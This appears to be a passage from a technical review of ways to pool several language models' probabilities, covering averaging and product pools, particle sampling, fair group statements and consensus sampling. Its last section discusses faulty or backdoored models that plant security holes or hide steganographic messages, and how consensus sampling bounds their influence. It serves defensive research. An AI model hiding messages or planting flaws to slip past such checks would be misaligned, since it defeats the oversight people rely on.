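Averaging over whole texts has a limit that no choice of fixed weights can overcome. Let C be the set of correct texts, and let $A_k$ be the probability that model k writes one of them. The linear pool's probability of writing a correct text is

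$$\sum_{x\in C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p_k(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k A_k\ \le\ \max_k A_k$$

The equality holds because the order of addition doesn't matter, and the inequality holds because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. Drawing from the linear pool is the same as picking one model at random and letting it write the whole text. With equal weights, two models that are right 40 and 60 percent of the time give a pool that is right 50 percent of the time.

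The ceiling applies to a text drawn at random from the pool, not to the pool's most probable answer. Suppose the middle answer is right in the earlier example of two models with probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The average ranks it first, although each model's most probable answer is wrong. CUSP, which returns the answer with the largest pooled share, can benefit from this. The product pool can exceed the ceiling even for random draws, since it gives the middle answer a probability of 1 in this example.

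Weights that change from question to question can also help. The ceiling then applies to each question separately, so a system that gave more weight to the right model each time could beat the best single model overall. PackLLM, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, does something similar by weighting each model by how well it predicts the current text.

The proof doesn't strictly apply to GaC and UniTE, because averaging token by token gives a different distribution from averaging whole texts. But in Chan and colleagues' tests, both methods scored below the average score of the two models they combined. The tests paired models of unequal accuracy, and UniTE's developers had already reported poor results from combining such models.

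### Multiplying tokens and multiplying whole texts

A product pool also changes when a program applies it token by token. At each step t, the program multiplies the models' probabilities for every possible next token and rescales the results to sum to one. Let $Z_t$ be their sum before rescaling. The text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ then has the probability

$$\prod_{t}\frac{1}{Z_t}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})^{w_k}=\frac{\prod_k p_k(x)^{w_k}}{Z_1Z_2Z_3\cdots}$$

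where the steps include the decision to stop. The numerator is the product over whole texts, but the denominator differs from text to text. $Z_t$ is 1 if the models agree exactly about the next token, and it approaches 0 as they conflict. Dividing by it removes the penalty for reaching a point where the models disagree.

For example, suppose one model answers a question about physicists and another answers one about authors. Each model starts its answer with "Carl" half the time and "a" the other half. "Carl" is always followed by "Sagan". After "a", the physicist model continues with "scientist" 98 percent of the time and "writer" 2 percent, while the author model has these percentages reversed. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts gives "Carl Sagan" a probability of 0.78 and the other two answers 0.11 each. Multiplying token by token gives "Carl Sagan" 0.5 and the others 0.25 each,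 because the word "a" is chosen before the models' disagreement about the next word can affect its probability.

Chan and colleagues found the same problem in a real model. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and used token-level multiplication to generate 200 completions. They then scored each completion by both token-level and whole-text multiplication. Compared with the whole-text method, the token-level method gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

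To check which score was closer to the intended meaning, they computed each completion's probability after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these probabilities, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which was not significantly different from zero. This small illustration uses only one pair of prompts, but the formula shows that the distortion arises whenever some openings lead to more conflict than others.

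### The particle algorithm

Drawing from a whole-text average is easy, because a program can pick a model and let it write. The other pools have no such shortcut, so Chan and colleagues approximate them with sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method that develops many drafts in parallel. Each draft is called a particle and has a weight. With the product pool, the algorithm works as follows:

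1. Start with M empty drafts of equal weight.
2. For each unfinished draft, multiply the models' probabilities for every possible next token, and draw one token in proportion to the results.
3. Multiply the draft's weight by $Z_t$, the sum of those results.
4. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, draw M drafts from the current set with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal again. This copies promising drafts and discards poor ones.
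5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every draft is finished, then draw one draft in proportion to the final weights.

Step 3 restores the penalty that token-level multiplication removes. Suppose five of ten drafts begin with "Carl" and five with "a". At the next step, $Z_t$ is 1 for the "Carl" drafts and 0.28 for the others. The "Carl" drafts then have a weight of 5 out of a total of 6.4, or 78 percent, which matches the exact answer.

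The program decides when to redraw by computing an effective number of drafts, $(\sum_m W_m)^2/\sum_m W_m^2$, from the weights $W_m$. Ten equally weighted drafts count as 10, and the drafts in the example count as 7.6. Chan and colleagues redrew whenever this number fell below 90 percent of M. With a single draft, the method reduces to ordinary token-level combination, and as M grows, it approaches the exact whole-text pool. If the models have different vocabularies, the same algorithm runs on bytes instead of tokens.

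Redrawing made little difference. On three tasks, accuracy varied by at most 0.8 points across thresholds, including one that never triggered a redraw. Most of the benefit at ten drafts therefore comes from the weights.

### Tests on five tasks

Chan and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 14B. The tasks were sorting words alphabetically, writing SQL database queries, writing structured data in JSON to fit a specification, grade-school maths (GSM8K) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). Each test used 100 examples, ten drafts and five repetitions. Accuracy is the share of the final weight on correct answers, which equals the expected accuracy of one answer drawn at random in proportion to the weights.

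The main experiments combined two prompts for the same model. The table compares four pools with the better of the two prompts.

| Task and model | Better prompt | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, Llama | 37.1% | 43.2% | 41.2% | 37.5% | 35.3% |
| Sorting, Qwen | 13.6% | 16.0% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Sorting, Phi | 26.2% | 29.0% | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.1% |
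| SQL, Llama | 36.9% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| SQL, Qwen | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| SQL, Phi | 36.4% | 35.8% | 35.7% | 33.6% | 32.6% |
| JSON, Llama | 86.1% | 89.7% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| JSON, Qwen | 95.9% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| JSON, Phi | 87.8% | 88.3% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.1% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 84.8% | 79.1% | 77.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
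| GSM8K, Phi | 15.4% | 28.4% | 33.1% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| MMLU, Llama | 58.3% | 57.2% | 54.5% | 49.7% | 46.8% |
| MMLU, Qwen | 73.3% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 71.9% | 71.6% |
| MMLU, Phi | 77.2% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 74.2% | 73.6% |

The minimum beat the average in all 15 cases, and the product beat the average in 14 and tied with it in one. It is less certain that combining prompts is worthwhile at all, because the minimum beat the better single prompt in only nine cases and the product did so in only eight. Chan and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent on every task except MMLU, but SQL with Phi, JSON with Qwen and GSM8K with Qwen also showed no gain. The largest gain, on GSM8K with Phi, is hard to interpret. Phi is the largest of the three models but scored only 15.4 and 5.3 percent with the two prompts, which suggests that the prompts suited it badly.

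Some averages scored above the theoretical ceiling. For example, with Llama on SQL, the two prompts scored 36.8 and 36.9 percent, and their average scored 39.3 percent. This is possible because ten drafts only approximate the exact pool.

Chan and colleagues suggest that combining two prompts helps most when both do moderately well on the same example, because the combined distribution can then put more probability on the answers they share. Combining helps little if one prompt already succeeds or both fail. Using more than two prompts helped Llama and Phi further, but lowered Qwen's accuracy on sorting and SQL.

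Combining different models gave similar gains. On sorting, the product of Llama's and Phi's probabilities scored 44.2 percent, while Llama alone scored 37.1 percent with the same prompt.

The method is slow. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds to answer one prompt. Combining two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds, and the particle algorithm took 4.62 seconds with ten drafts and 19.5 seconds with 75. Combining different models byte by byte took 76 to 155 seconds with ten drafts.

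All five tasks have answers that a program can mark right or wrong. None of the tests covered open-ended writing, models trained specifically for reasoning, or models larger than 14 billion parameters. For a group statement, the whole-text minimum is attractive in principle because it favours texts to which no member's model gives a low probability. But a model's probability of writing a statement is not the same as a person's approval of it, and the probability also falls as the text gets longer.

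### When every member gains from a pool

The product favours texts that all the models find fairly probable, but that doesn't guarantee that each member does better in the pool than on its own. Lee, Kondor and Ngo examine this question in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, whose main subject is competing tendencies within a single model. They let each member i value an outcome x at $\log p_i(x)$, the logarithm of the probability that the member itself gives it. A member's gain from a pool P is

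$$\Delta_i=\sum_x P(x)\log p_i(x)-\sum_x p_i(x)\log p_i(x)$$

The first sum is the average value to member i of outcomes drawn from the pool. The second is the average value to member i of outcomes drawn from its own distribution. The gain is positive if member i typically assigns higher probability to the pool's outcomes than to outcomes from its own distribution.

With only two outcomes, at least one of two members with different probabilities must lose. If member i gives the first outcome probability $x_i$ and the pool gives it x, the gain simplifies to

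$$\Delta_i=(x-x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

The pooled probability always lies between the two members' probabilities. If both are above one half, pooling raises the lower one and reduces the higher one. For example, members at 0.6 and 0.9 have a product pool of 0.79, so the first gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the members give different outcomes the higher probability, pooling moves each away from the outcome it rated more likely, and both lose.

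The linear pool can't benefit everyone either, however many outcomes there are. The proof uses the entropy, or spread, of each distribution, written H. The gain is equal to

$$\Delta_i=H(p_i)-H(P)-D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_i)$$

where the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An average of different distributions has a higher entropy than its members have on average. The weighted sum of the members' gains is therefore negative, so somebody must lose.

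With a product pool and at least three outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose two members both give a shared favourite a probability of 0.899. Each also has a private alternative, to which it gives 0.1 and the other member gives 0.001. An equally weighted product pool gives the shared favourite 0.978 and each alternative 0.011. Both members gain about 0.13 because the pool gives their shared favourite more probability than either member does alone.

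This notion of benefit is limited because it compares the pool with a member that draws its outcomes at random. In the example, each member would gain about 0.23, nearly twice as much as it gains from the pool, by always choosing its own favourite. So part of what counts as a benefit of cooperation is just reduced randomness.

Many groups can't achieve even this. In the example with texts a, b and c, the product pool favours the compromise text, but both members lose about 0.81 by their own scores. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that in some groups, every choice of positive weights makes at least one member worse off. They also show that if a member is itself a product pool of several distributions, it can gain from joining a larger pool while one of those distributions loses. A model that represents a whole faction could therefore benefit from a pool that makes someone in the faction worse off.

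### Repeated multiplication in a network

Models can also pool their probabilities again and again while each one continues to learn from its own users. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, works out which collective decision results. In each round, agent v takes a weighted geometric mean of the distributions it observes, then shifts it towards responses with a high reward by its own standard:

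$$q_{v,t+1}(y)\ \propto\ \prod_u q_{u,t}(y)^{a_{vu}}\;e^{\,r_v(y)/\beta_v}$$

Here $q_{u,t}(y)$ is the probability that agent u gives response y in round t, $a_{vu}$ is the weight that v places on u, and $r_v(y)$ is v's reward for y. The higher the temperature $\beta_v$, the closer v stays to the average of the agents it observes.

In logarithms, every round averages the agents' positions and adds $r_v(y)/\beta_v$. Repeated averaging eventually gives each agent a fixed share of influence, $\pi_v$, which is large if influential agents pay attention to it. If influence can flow from every agent to every other and doesn't merely alternate between groups, all the agents end up giving nearly all their probability to the response with the highest value of

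$$\sum_v\frac{\pi_v}{\beta_v}\,r_v(y)$$

This rule follows from who observes whom and how cautious each agent is, so nobody has to choose it. In a network with one central agent, each of the others gives the centre a share a of its attention, and the centre gives them a share b in total. The centre's influence is then a/(a + b). If a is twice b, the centre has two thirds of the influence, regardless of how many other agents there are.

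The rule counts the strength of preferences, so one agent can outweigh two. In Vojnović's example, a central agent with a quarter of the influence values response A at 6 and B at 0. Two other agents, with three eighths each, value A at 0 and B at 1. With equal temperatures, A wins by 1.5 to 0.75. An agent can also increase its own weight by scaling up its rewards. If the agents instead judge each response by how often it would beat the responses the others currently favour, B wins, because even the strongest preference counts as no more than a certain victory.

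An agent that never updates prevents the others from settling on a single response. If the central agent in the example never updates and the other two each give it a fifth of their attention, both end with a probability of 0.71 for A and 0.26 for B, so most of their probability is still on a response they prefer less.

Vojnović tested the main result with three copies of a small language model, each trained towards a different quality that human raters had scored. Each prompt came with two ready-made responses. One copy was given extra weight, through either a lower temperature or more attention from the others. On the prompts where this weighting changed the predicted winner, the group favoured the new winner after 25 rounds in 94 percent of cases with the lower temperature and 93 percent with the extra attention. The test measured only the choice between the two responses, not what the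 models would have written themselves.

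## Writing a fair group statement token by token, from 2024

The models in an ensemble can also represent people or communities, so that the text they produce together is a group statement.

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built an early system of this kind. They wanted general-purpose models, including ones whose parameters a company keeps private, to reflect many viewpoints without retraining. They fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media posts, most of them American. When a user asks about a contested issue, each of these community models writes a comment, and the main model uses the comments in one of three modes:

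- In Overton mode, named after the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable, the main model summarises all the comments in one response.
- In steerable mode, it picks the comment that best reflects a value or group the user has named, and bases its response on that comment.
- In distributional mode, it answers a multiple-choice question once with each comment. A program then combines the six sets of probabilities in a linear pool, with weights that can match each community's share of the population.

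On average, all three modes beat the main model alone. In Overton mode, the responses reflected more of the values that a reference dataset lists for each situation, but still only 29 percent with ChatGPT and 15 percent with Llama 2 13B. In steerable mode, ChatGPT predicted an American group's most common survey answer 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent on its own. In distributional mode, the distance between the models' answers and those of real survey respondents fell by 14.9 percent on average. The improvement was largest for the United States (25.8 percent) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3 percent), as one would expect from the training data. Adding a seventh model trained on African culture reduced the distance for African countries by a further 6.7 percent.

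In Overton mode, much of the response's content depends on the main model. Feng and colleagues found that responses reflected only 51 percent of the community models' comments, and that 34 percent of their sentences came from no comment.

The system did worse on medical questions. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) tested it with seven main models, and for six of them it covered fewer of the relevant values than the main model did alone. With ChatGPT, coverage fell from 26.7 to 18.1 percent. The paper's own system, EthosAgents, replaces the community models with six personas that a language model invents for each case, such as a "public health steward" who values collective wellbeing. It covered more values than the main model alone for four of the seven. For a fifth, Qwen2.5-14B, the paper gives two conflicting figures, one above the model's own score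 and one below it. With Qwen2.5-7B, coverage rose from 32.4 percent to 44.3 percent with six personas and to 38.0 percent with one. But responses built from invented personas can cover many values without expressing what any real community thinks.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that trains one small model to present several perspectives, without separate representatives.

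### A tree of possible texts

None of these systems guarantees fairness, because the main model's output need not reflect any given community's comment. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, make a similar criticism of the Habermas Machine and generative social choice, where a language model determines the content of the drafts in ways that aren't explained. They apply a fairness criterion while generating the text, as does Blair's (2025) master's thesis, *Deliberative Machines*.

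Blair and Larson treat writing as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token or ends the text, so the possible texts form a tree that branches at every token. Each person i is represented by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The person's utility for a complete text x is $p_i(x)$, the probability that this model would generate it. To choose a single text, Blair and Larson use the logarithm of this utility, which is a sum of scores for the individual tokens. At each step, a reference language model given everyone's opinions proposes the most likely next tokens, so it influences which texts the group can choose from.

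Blair and Larson's 2026 version of the paper includes an example with two people, one who wants solar power and one who wants nuclear. The statement begins "We should". The solar supporter's representative continues with "invest in clean energy" with probability 0.7, and then with "with a diverse portfolio" with probability 0.8, so that text has a utility of 0.56. The complete tree has four texts:

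| Text | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both people have their highest utility for the diverse portfolio, so any sensible rule would choose it.

### A lottery that no coalition can block

The choice is harder if the diverse portfolio isn't available. Of the other three texts, "go nuclear" has the highest total utility, but it gives the solar supporter a utility of only 0.20. Blair and Larson's alternative is a lottery, which assigns a probability to each text and then draws one.

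Their fairness condition is the ex-ante core, where "ex-ante" means before the draw. It gives every coalition control over a share of the probability equal to its share of the people. If $U_i(p)$ is person i's average utility under lottery p, then p is in the ex-ante core if no coalition S of the n people has another lottery q such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(q)\ \ge\ U_i(p)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

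with a strict inequality for at least one member. Choosing "go nuclear" for certain fails this test. The solar supporter is half of the group, and half of 0.49 is 0.245, which is more than 0.20.

The lottery that maximises Nash welfare, the product of the two people's average utilities, passes. It draws "go nuclear" with probability 0.69 and the solar text with probability 0.31. This gives the solar supporter an average utility of 0.29 and the nuclear supporter 0.46, compared with the most they could get by acting alone, 0.245 and 0.30. Together, they can't improve the result for one without making it worse for the other, because such a change would raise the product, which is already at its maximum. The nuclear text gets more than half the probability because the solar supporter minds it less than the nuclear supporter minds the solar text.

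The same holds for any number of people and texts. Suppose p maximises Nash welfare. Shifting a little probability from p towards any other lottery q can't increase the product, and calculus turns this fact into the inequality

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(p)}\ \le\ n$$

If a coalition S could block p with q, every member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be larger. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which contradicts the inequality.

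To produce the text token by token, the program adds up the lottery's probabilities for all the texts that share an opening. Let $P(s)$ be this sum for the opening s. The program then adds token a with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{P(s\text{ followed by }a)}{P(s)}$$

For example, if two texts with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 share an opening, the program chooses that opening with probability 0.3 and continues with the first text two times out of three. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives each text's original probability, so the token-by-token version is in the core too.

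Blair and Larson checked the result on small artificial trees with 81 texts. No coalition could block the Nash lottery, however polarised the simulated people were. Coalitions could block both a random choice among the texts and the text with the highest total utility, and they had more to gain from doing so as polarisation increased.

The guarantee covers the lottery but not its result, so the solar supporter has to accept "go nuclear" if the program draws it. For texts of realistic length, the utilities are also a strange measure of preference. Suppose a representative gives each token a probability of 0.6 in one 50-token text and 0.5 in another. The first text then has about 9,100 times the utility of the second. By this measure, the person would rather have a one-in-a-thousand chance of the first text than be certain of getting the second.

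### Too many texts to compare

Finding the best lottery for a given list of texts takes reasonable time, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Even with only two options per token, there are about 10¹⁵ texts of 50 tokens.

Blair and Larson's remedy is chunking, in which the program chooses a block of tokens at a time. With blocks of ten tokens and two options per block, a 50-token text requires only five choices, which leaves 32 possible texts. The Nash lottery over these texts is still in the core, but only relative to coalitions that choose from the same 32. Blair and Larson compare this to real elections, which people judge by the candidates who ran rather than by everyone who was eligible. But people usually decide for themselves whether to run, whereas here the designers and the reference model determine which texts remain.

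Chunking can remove a text that everyone likes. In the energy example, removing the diverse portfolio cuts Nash welfare from 0.35 to 0.13. Blair and Larson prove that chunking can reduce Nash welfare by any factor. Suppose two people each have a utility of 0.9 for one text and 0.01 for another, and chunking removes the first. Nash welfare falls from 0.81 to 0.0001, a factor of 8,100, and lowering the 0.01 increases that factor without limit. Adding texts never lowers Nash welfare, so a program can start with a small tree and expand it for as long as time allows.

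### Searching for one statement

Most groups want a single statement rather than a lottery over statements, so Blair and Larson look for the text with the highest egalitarian welfare. A text's egalitarian welfare is its lowest log-probability under any representative. The text that maximizes it is also the most probable text under the whole-text minimum pool. Since they can't check every text, they use two approximate searches.

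Finite lookahead examines every continuation up to a fixed length. The main experiment looked four tokens ahead, with two options for each token. The method scores each continuation by the utility of the worst-off person, adds only the first token of the best one, and repeats. A program that looked only one token ahead might keep choosing vague words, because no representative gives them a very low probability. Finite lookahead can accept a controversial word if a suitable qualification follows.

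Beam search works on several unfinished texts at once, four in the main experiment. At each step it extends all of them, scores the results in the same way and keeps the best four. After either search, a language model tidies up the ending.

Neither search has a fairness guarantee. Egalitarian welfare also depends on comparing utilities between people, so if one person's representative gives every text a low probability, perhaps because that person writes in an unusual style, the search will mostly optimize for that person. The Nash lottery avoids such comparisons, and multiplying one person's utilities by ten changes neither the best lottery nor the core.

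### Which words the representatives respond to

Token-by-token search works only if a representative's probabilities change at the words that matter to the person it represents. Earlier research had found this in models trained on people's preferences. Blair and Larson instead used ordinary models with a prompt as representatives, so they ran what they call a credit-assignment test on Llama 3.1 8B to check for this.

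In one case, the prompt gave the user's time of day as morning. The researchers compared two versions of a short passage about a meal, one with "spaghetti" and one with "pancakes". For each token, they measured how much the prompt changed the log-probability relative to an empty profile, then how much this change differed between the two versions. The difference was largest at the swapped word, where it was 4.3 standard deviations above the passage's average. With a prompt in favour of stricter gun control, swapping "less" for "more" before "strict" gave a difference 2.1 standard deviations above average.

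This is weak evidence because the test's design favours that result. The text before the swapped word is identical in the two versions, so the difference there is zero. The tokens after the swapped word are also the same, and only their context differs. The test used only four short passages, and only one concerned a political opinion.

### Results on three Habermas Machine topics

The main experiment used opinions from three of the Habermas Machine's discussions, with four or five people in each. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new statements and represented every person. Blair and Larson measured each statement by its perplexity, which is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability per token. Their score for a text of T tokens is the perplexity for the worst-off person:

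$$\max_i\ \exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_i(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Lower scores are better. A score of 2.87 means the worst-off person's representative gave the tokens an average probability of 0.35. Best-of-4 writes four complete statements and keeps the one with the best score. The prompted Habermas Machine uses Llama for every step, while the original statements came from DeepMind's fine-tuned Chinchilla.

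| Method | Golden age of democracy? | UK ties to Europe | Animals for food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best-of-4 | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

Beam search also had the best score, 3.29 against 6.17 for best-of-4, in a single run with the 41 Bowling Green residents whose comments PROSE had used.

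These scores are weak evidence of which statement people would prefer. The two searches are designed to minimise nearly the same quantity that the experiment measures, computed by the same model. The Habermas Machine is designed for a different objective, and its original statements came from a different model, which alone could make them less probable under Llama. Neither the participants nor anyone else was asked to rate the new statements.

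### Scores from other models

A second experiment, in the paper's appendix, is more informative because it uses other models as judges. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five topics and guided the searches. Blair and Larson then scored the statements with both Gemma and Llama. They also had GPT-4.1 rank the six methods' statements on behalf of each person and recorded each method's worst rank.

| Method | Perplexity under Gemma | Perplexity under Llama | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 |
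|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best-of-5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Finite lookahead and beam search both beat best-of-10 on Gemma's own score but lost even to best-of-5 on Llama's. GPT-4.1 put finite lookahead last and beam search only slightly ahead of the Habermas Machine. The searches seem to have found wording that suits Gemma's probabilities in particular. Widening the beam from four unfinished texts to eight worsened the scores on all three measures.

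Perplexity appears to be a poor target for a search that can adjust every token, but still usable for choosing among drafts that a model has written normally. Choosing the best of 50 whole drafts by perplexity, instead of taking a single draft, improved Llama's score from 11.92 to 7.58, and GPT-4.1's rankings improved as the number of drafts grew.

The statement on democracy suggests one reason. Two of the five participants said that we are living in a golden age of democracy, but the beam-search statement begins "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". The word "not" reverses the meaning but is only one of about 45 tokens. If its probability fell from 0.9 to 0.01 for someone who disagreed, the perplexity of the whole statement would rise by only about 10 percent. The best-of-4 statement scored much worse but included both sides, noting that many people enjoy relatively high levels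 of democratic freedom while calling for more accountable government.

Other measures based on text have the same problem. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested text encoders on an opinion and two other statements: one that agreed with it in different words, and one that reversed it in nearly the same words. Three widely used encoders scored the agreeing statement as more similar to the opinion in only 6 to 27 percent of cases.

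Larger models may not make a text's probability a much better measure of how much a person would like it. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 models on multiple-choice questions, both by asking for the answer directly and by turning the options into statements and checking which statement the model gave the highest probability. Direct answers became much more accurate as models grew, while the probability method improved only slowly. The questions had right answers, so the result may not carry over to preferences. If it does, asking a representative how much a person would like a text will benefit more from better models than using the text's probability.

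Blair and Larson found a fairly weak correlation between these probabilities and people's own ratings, and they list building more faithful representatives as a priority for future work. For now, they recommend using the statements as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

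## Limiting the influence of faulty models, from 2025

The pooling methods described so far give every model some influence over the text, including one that is broken or tampered with. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, asked how to combine models when some may be unsafe and nobody knows which. An unsafe model can plant a security hole in code or hide a secret message in an ordinary picture (steganography), and cryptographers have proved that some tampering of this kind can't be detected from the output alone.

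If two models independently write the same text, it is probably not the product of a fault in one of them. Two models almost never write the same long text, but a program can compute how likely each model was to produce a given text, so Kalai and colleagues compare those probabilities instead.

### The median distribution

Suppose two safe models and one faulty model choose among three texts, the last of which is unsafe:

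| Text | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Faulty model | Average | Median, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.350 | 0.500 |
| b | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.050 | 0.349 | 0.499 |
| Unsafe | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.301 | 0.001 |

The average produces the unsafe text 30 percent of the time, because the faulty model's probability of 0.9 has a weight of one third regardless of the probabilities the other models assign. The median distribution takes the middle probability for each text and rescales these so they sum to 1, which reduces the chance of producing the unsafe text to about 0.1 percent.

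The product and minimum pools can do even worse than the average, because any model can rule out a text by giving it a probability of 0. If the faulty model gave the unsafe text a probability of 1, it would rule out the other two texts and these pools would produce only the unsafe one, while the median would barely change.

Let S be a majority of the models, all of them safe, and let U be any set of unsafe texts. The overlap of the safe models is $\Delta(S)=\sum_y\min_{i\in S}p_i(y)$, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no text in common. Kalai and colleagues prove that the median distribution's probability of producing a text in U is at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities of doing so, divided by Δ(S).

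Because S is a majority, the median for each text lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. Before rescaling, the medians of the unsafe texts therefore add up to at most the safe models' total, and the medians of all texts add up to at least Δ(S). Dividing the first limit by the second gives the bound, which in the example is 0.002/0.8, or 0.25 percent.

The median distribution is hard to use because nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently. Its bound also depends on how much the safe models overlap, which nobody can calculate without knowing which models are safe.

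### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling avoids both problems by sometimes refusing to answer. The user chooses s, the number of the k models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The program then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a complete text y. This is a draw from the linear pool.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model, and sort these from the smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to the largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
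3. Return y with probability

$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{(i)}(y)}$$

4. Otherwise, try again. After R failures, abstain.

With s = 2, the program accepts the unsafe text in the table with probability 0.001/0.301, or about 0.3 percent, and text a with probability 0.225/0.35, or about 64 percent. If all three models gave a text the same probability, the program would always accept it. Setting s = k makes every ratio 1, which gives the ordinary average. Setting s = 1 and allowing unlimited attempts gives the whole-text minimum pool.

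The safety guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. On each attempt, the program draws y with a probability equal to the average over all k models, and then accepts it with the ratio above. The two averages over k cancel, so the chance of returning y on that attempt is the mean of its s smallest probabilities. That can't exceed the mean over any particular s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unsafe texts and at most R attempts gives

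$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output})\ \le\ R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)$$

where $p_{(i)}(U)$ is the i-th smallest of the models' probabilities of producing something unsafe. In the example, ten attempts give a bound of 1 percent, and the actual risk is 0.2 percent. The bound holds for every possible set U, so nobody has to define what counts as unsafe. It does assume that the program sees each model's true probabilities.

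The factor of R makes the method suitable only for harms that safe models almost never cause. In a talk about the paper, Kalai (2025) suggested that users might get past the safety training of current models about 5 percent of the time, and multiplying that by ten makes the guarantee useless. A safe model should hide a message or a deliberate security hole far more rarely. The method is also better suited to backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, than to prompts that defeat safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some of these prompts work on many models at once.

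Kalai and colleagues also limit how much secret information a faulty model can pass on. They show that the program's output has the same distribution as if the safe models had written R candidates and the faulty ones had influenced only which candidate, if any, was returned. This choice has R + 1 options, so it can carry at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 3.5 bits for ten candidates. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so an attacker could send a longer message over many prompts.

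### How often the program abstains

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is

$$Z=\sum_y\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)$$

so the program abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. Z measures how far the models agree, and it is 1 if they are all identical. In the example it is 0.45, and ten attempts all fail only 0.25 percent of the time.

A minority of faulty models can't reduce Z to zero if the safe models overlap. With three models, the second-smallest probability of a text is never below the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, so Z is at least half their overlap. With an overlap of 0.2, the program therefore abstains at most $0.9^R$ of the time, which is 35 percent for ten attempts and 0.5 percent for fifty. But fifty attempts also allow five times as much risk as ten. Kalai and colleagues prove that any other rule that abstains no more often has a higher worst-case risk relative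 to the safe models.

### Safe models with little overlap

The main difficulty is that even safe models may overlap very little on long texts. Suppose two safe models make a series of independent choices between two equally good phrasings, and one picks the first phrasing 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Their overlap is 0.8 after one choice but only 0.04 after a hundred. If a third, faulty model has no texts in common with them, all ten of ten attempts fail 80 percent of the time. Real models may overlap more than this, because a model that continues a text tends to follow the conventions already in it, whichever model began it.

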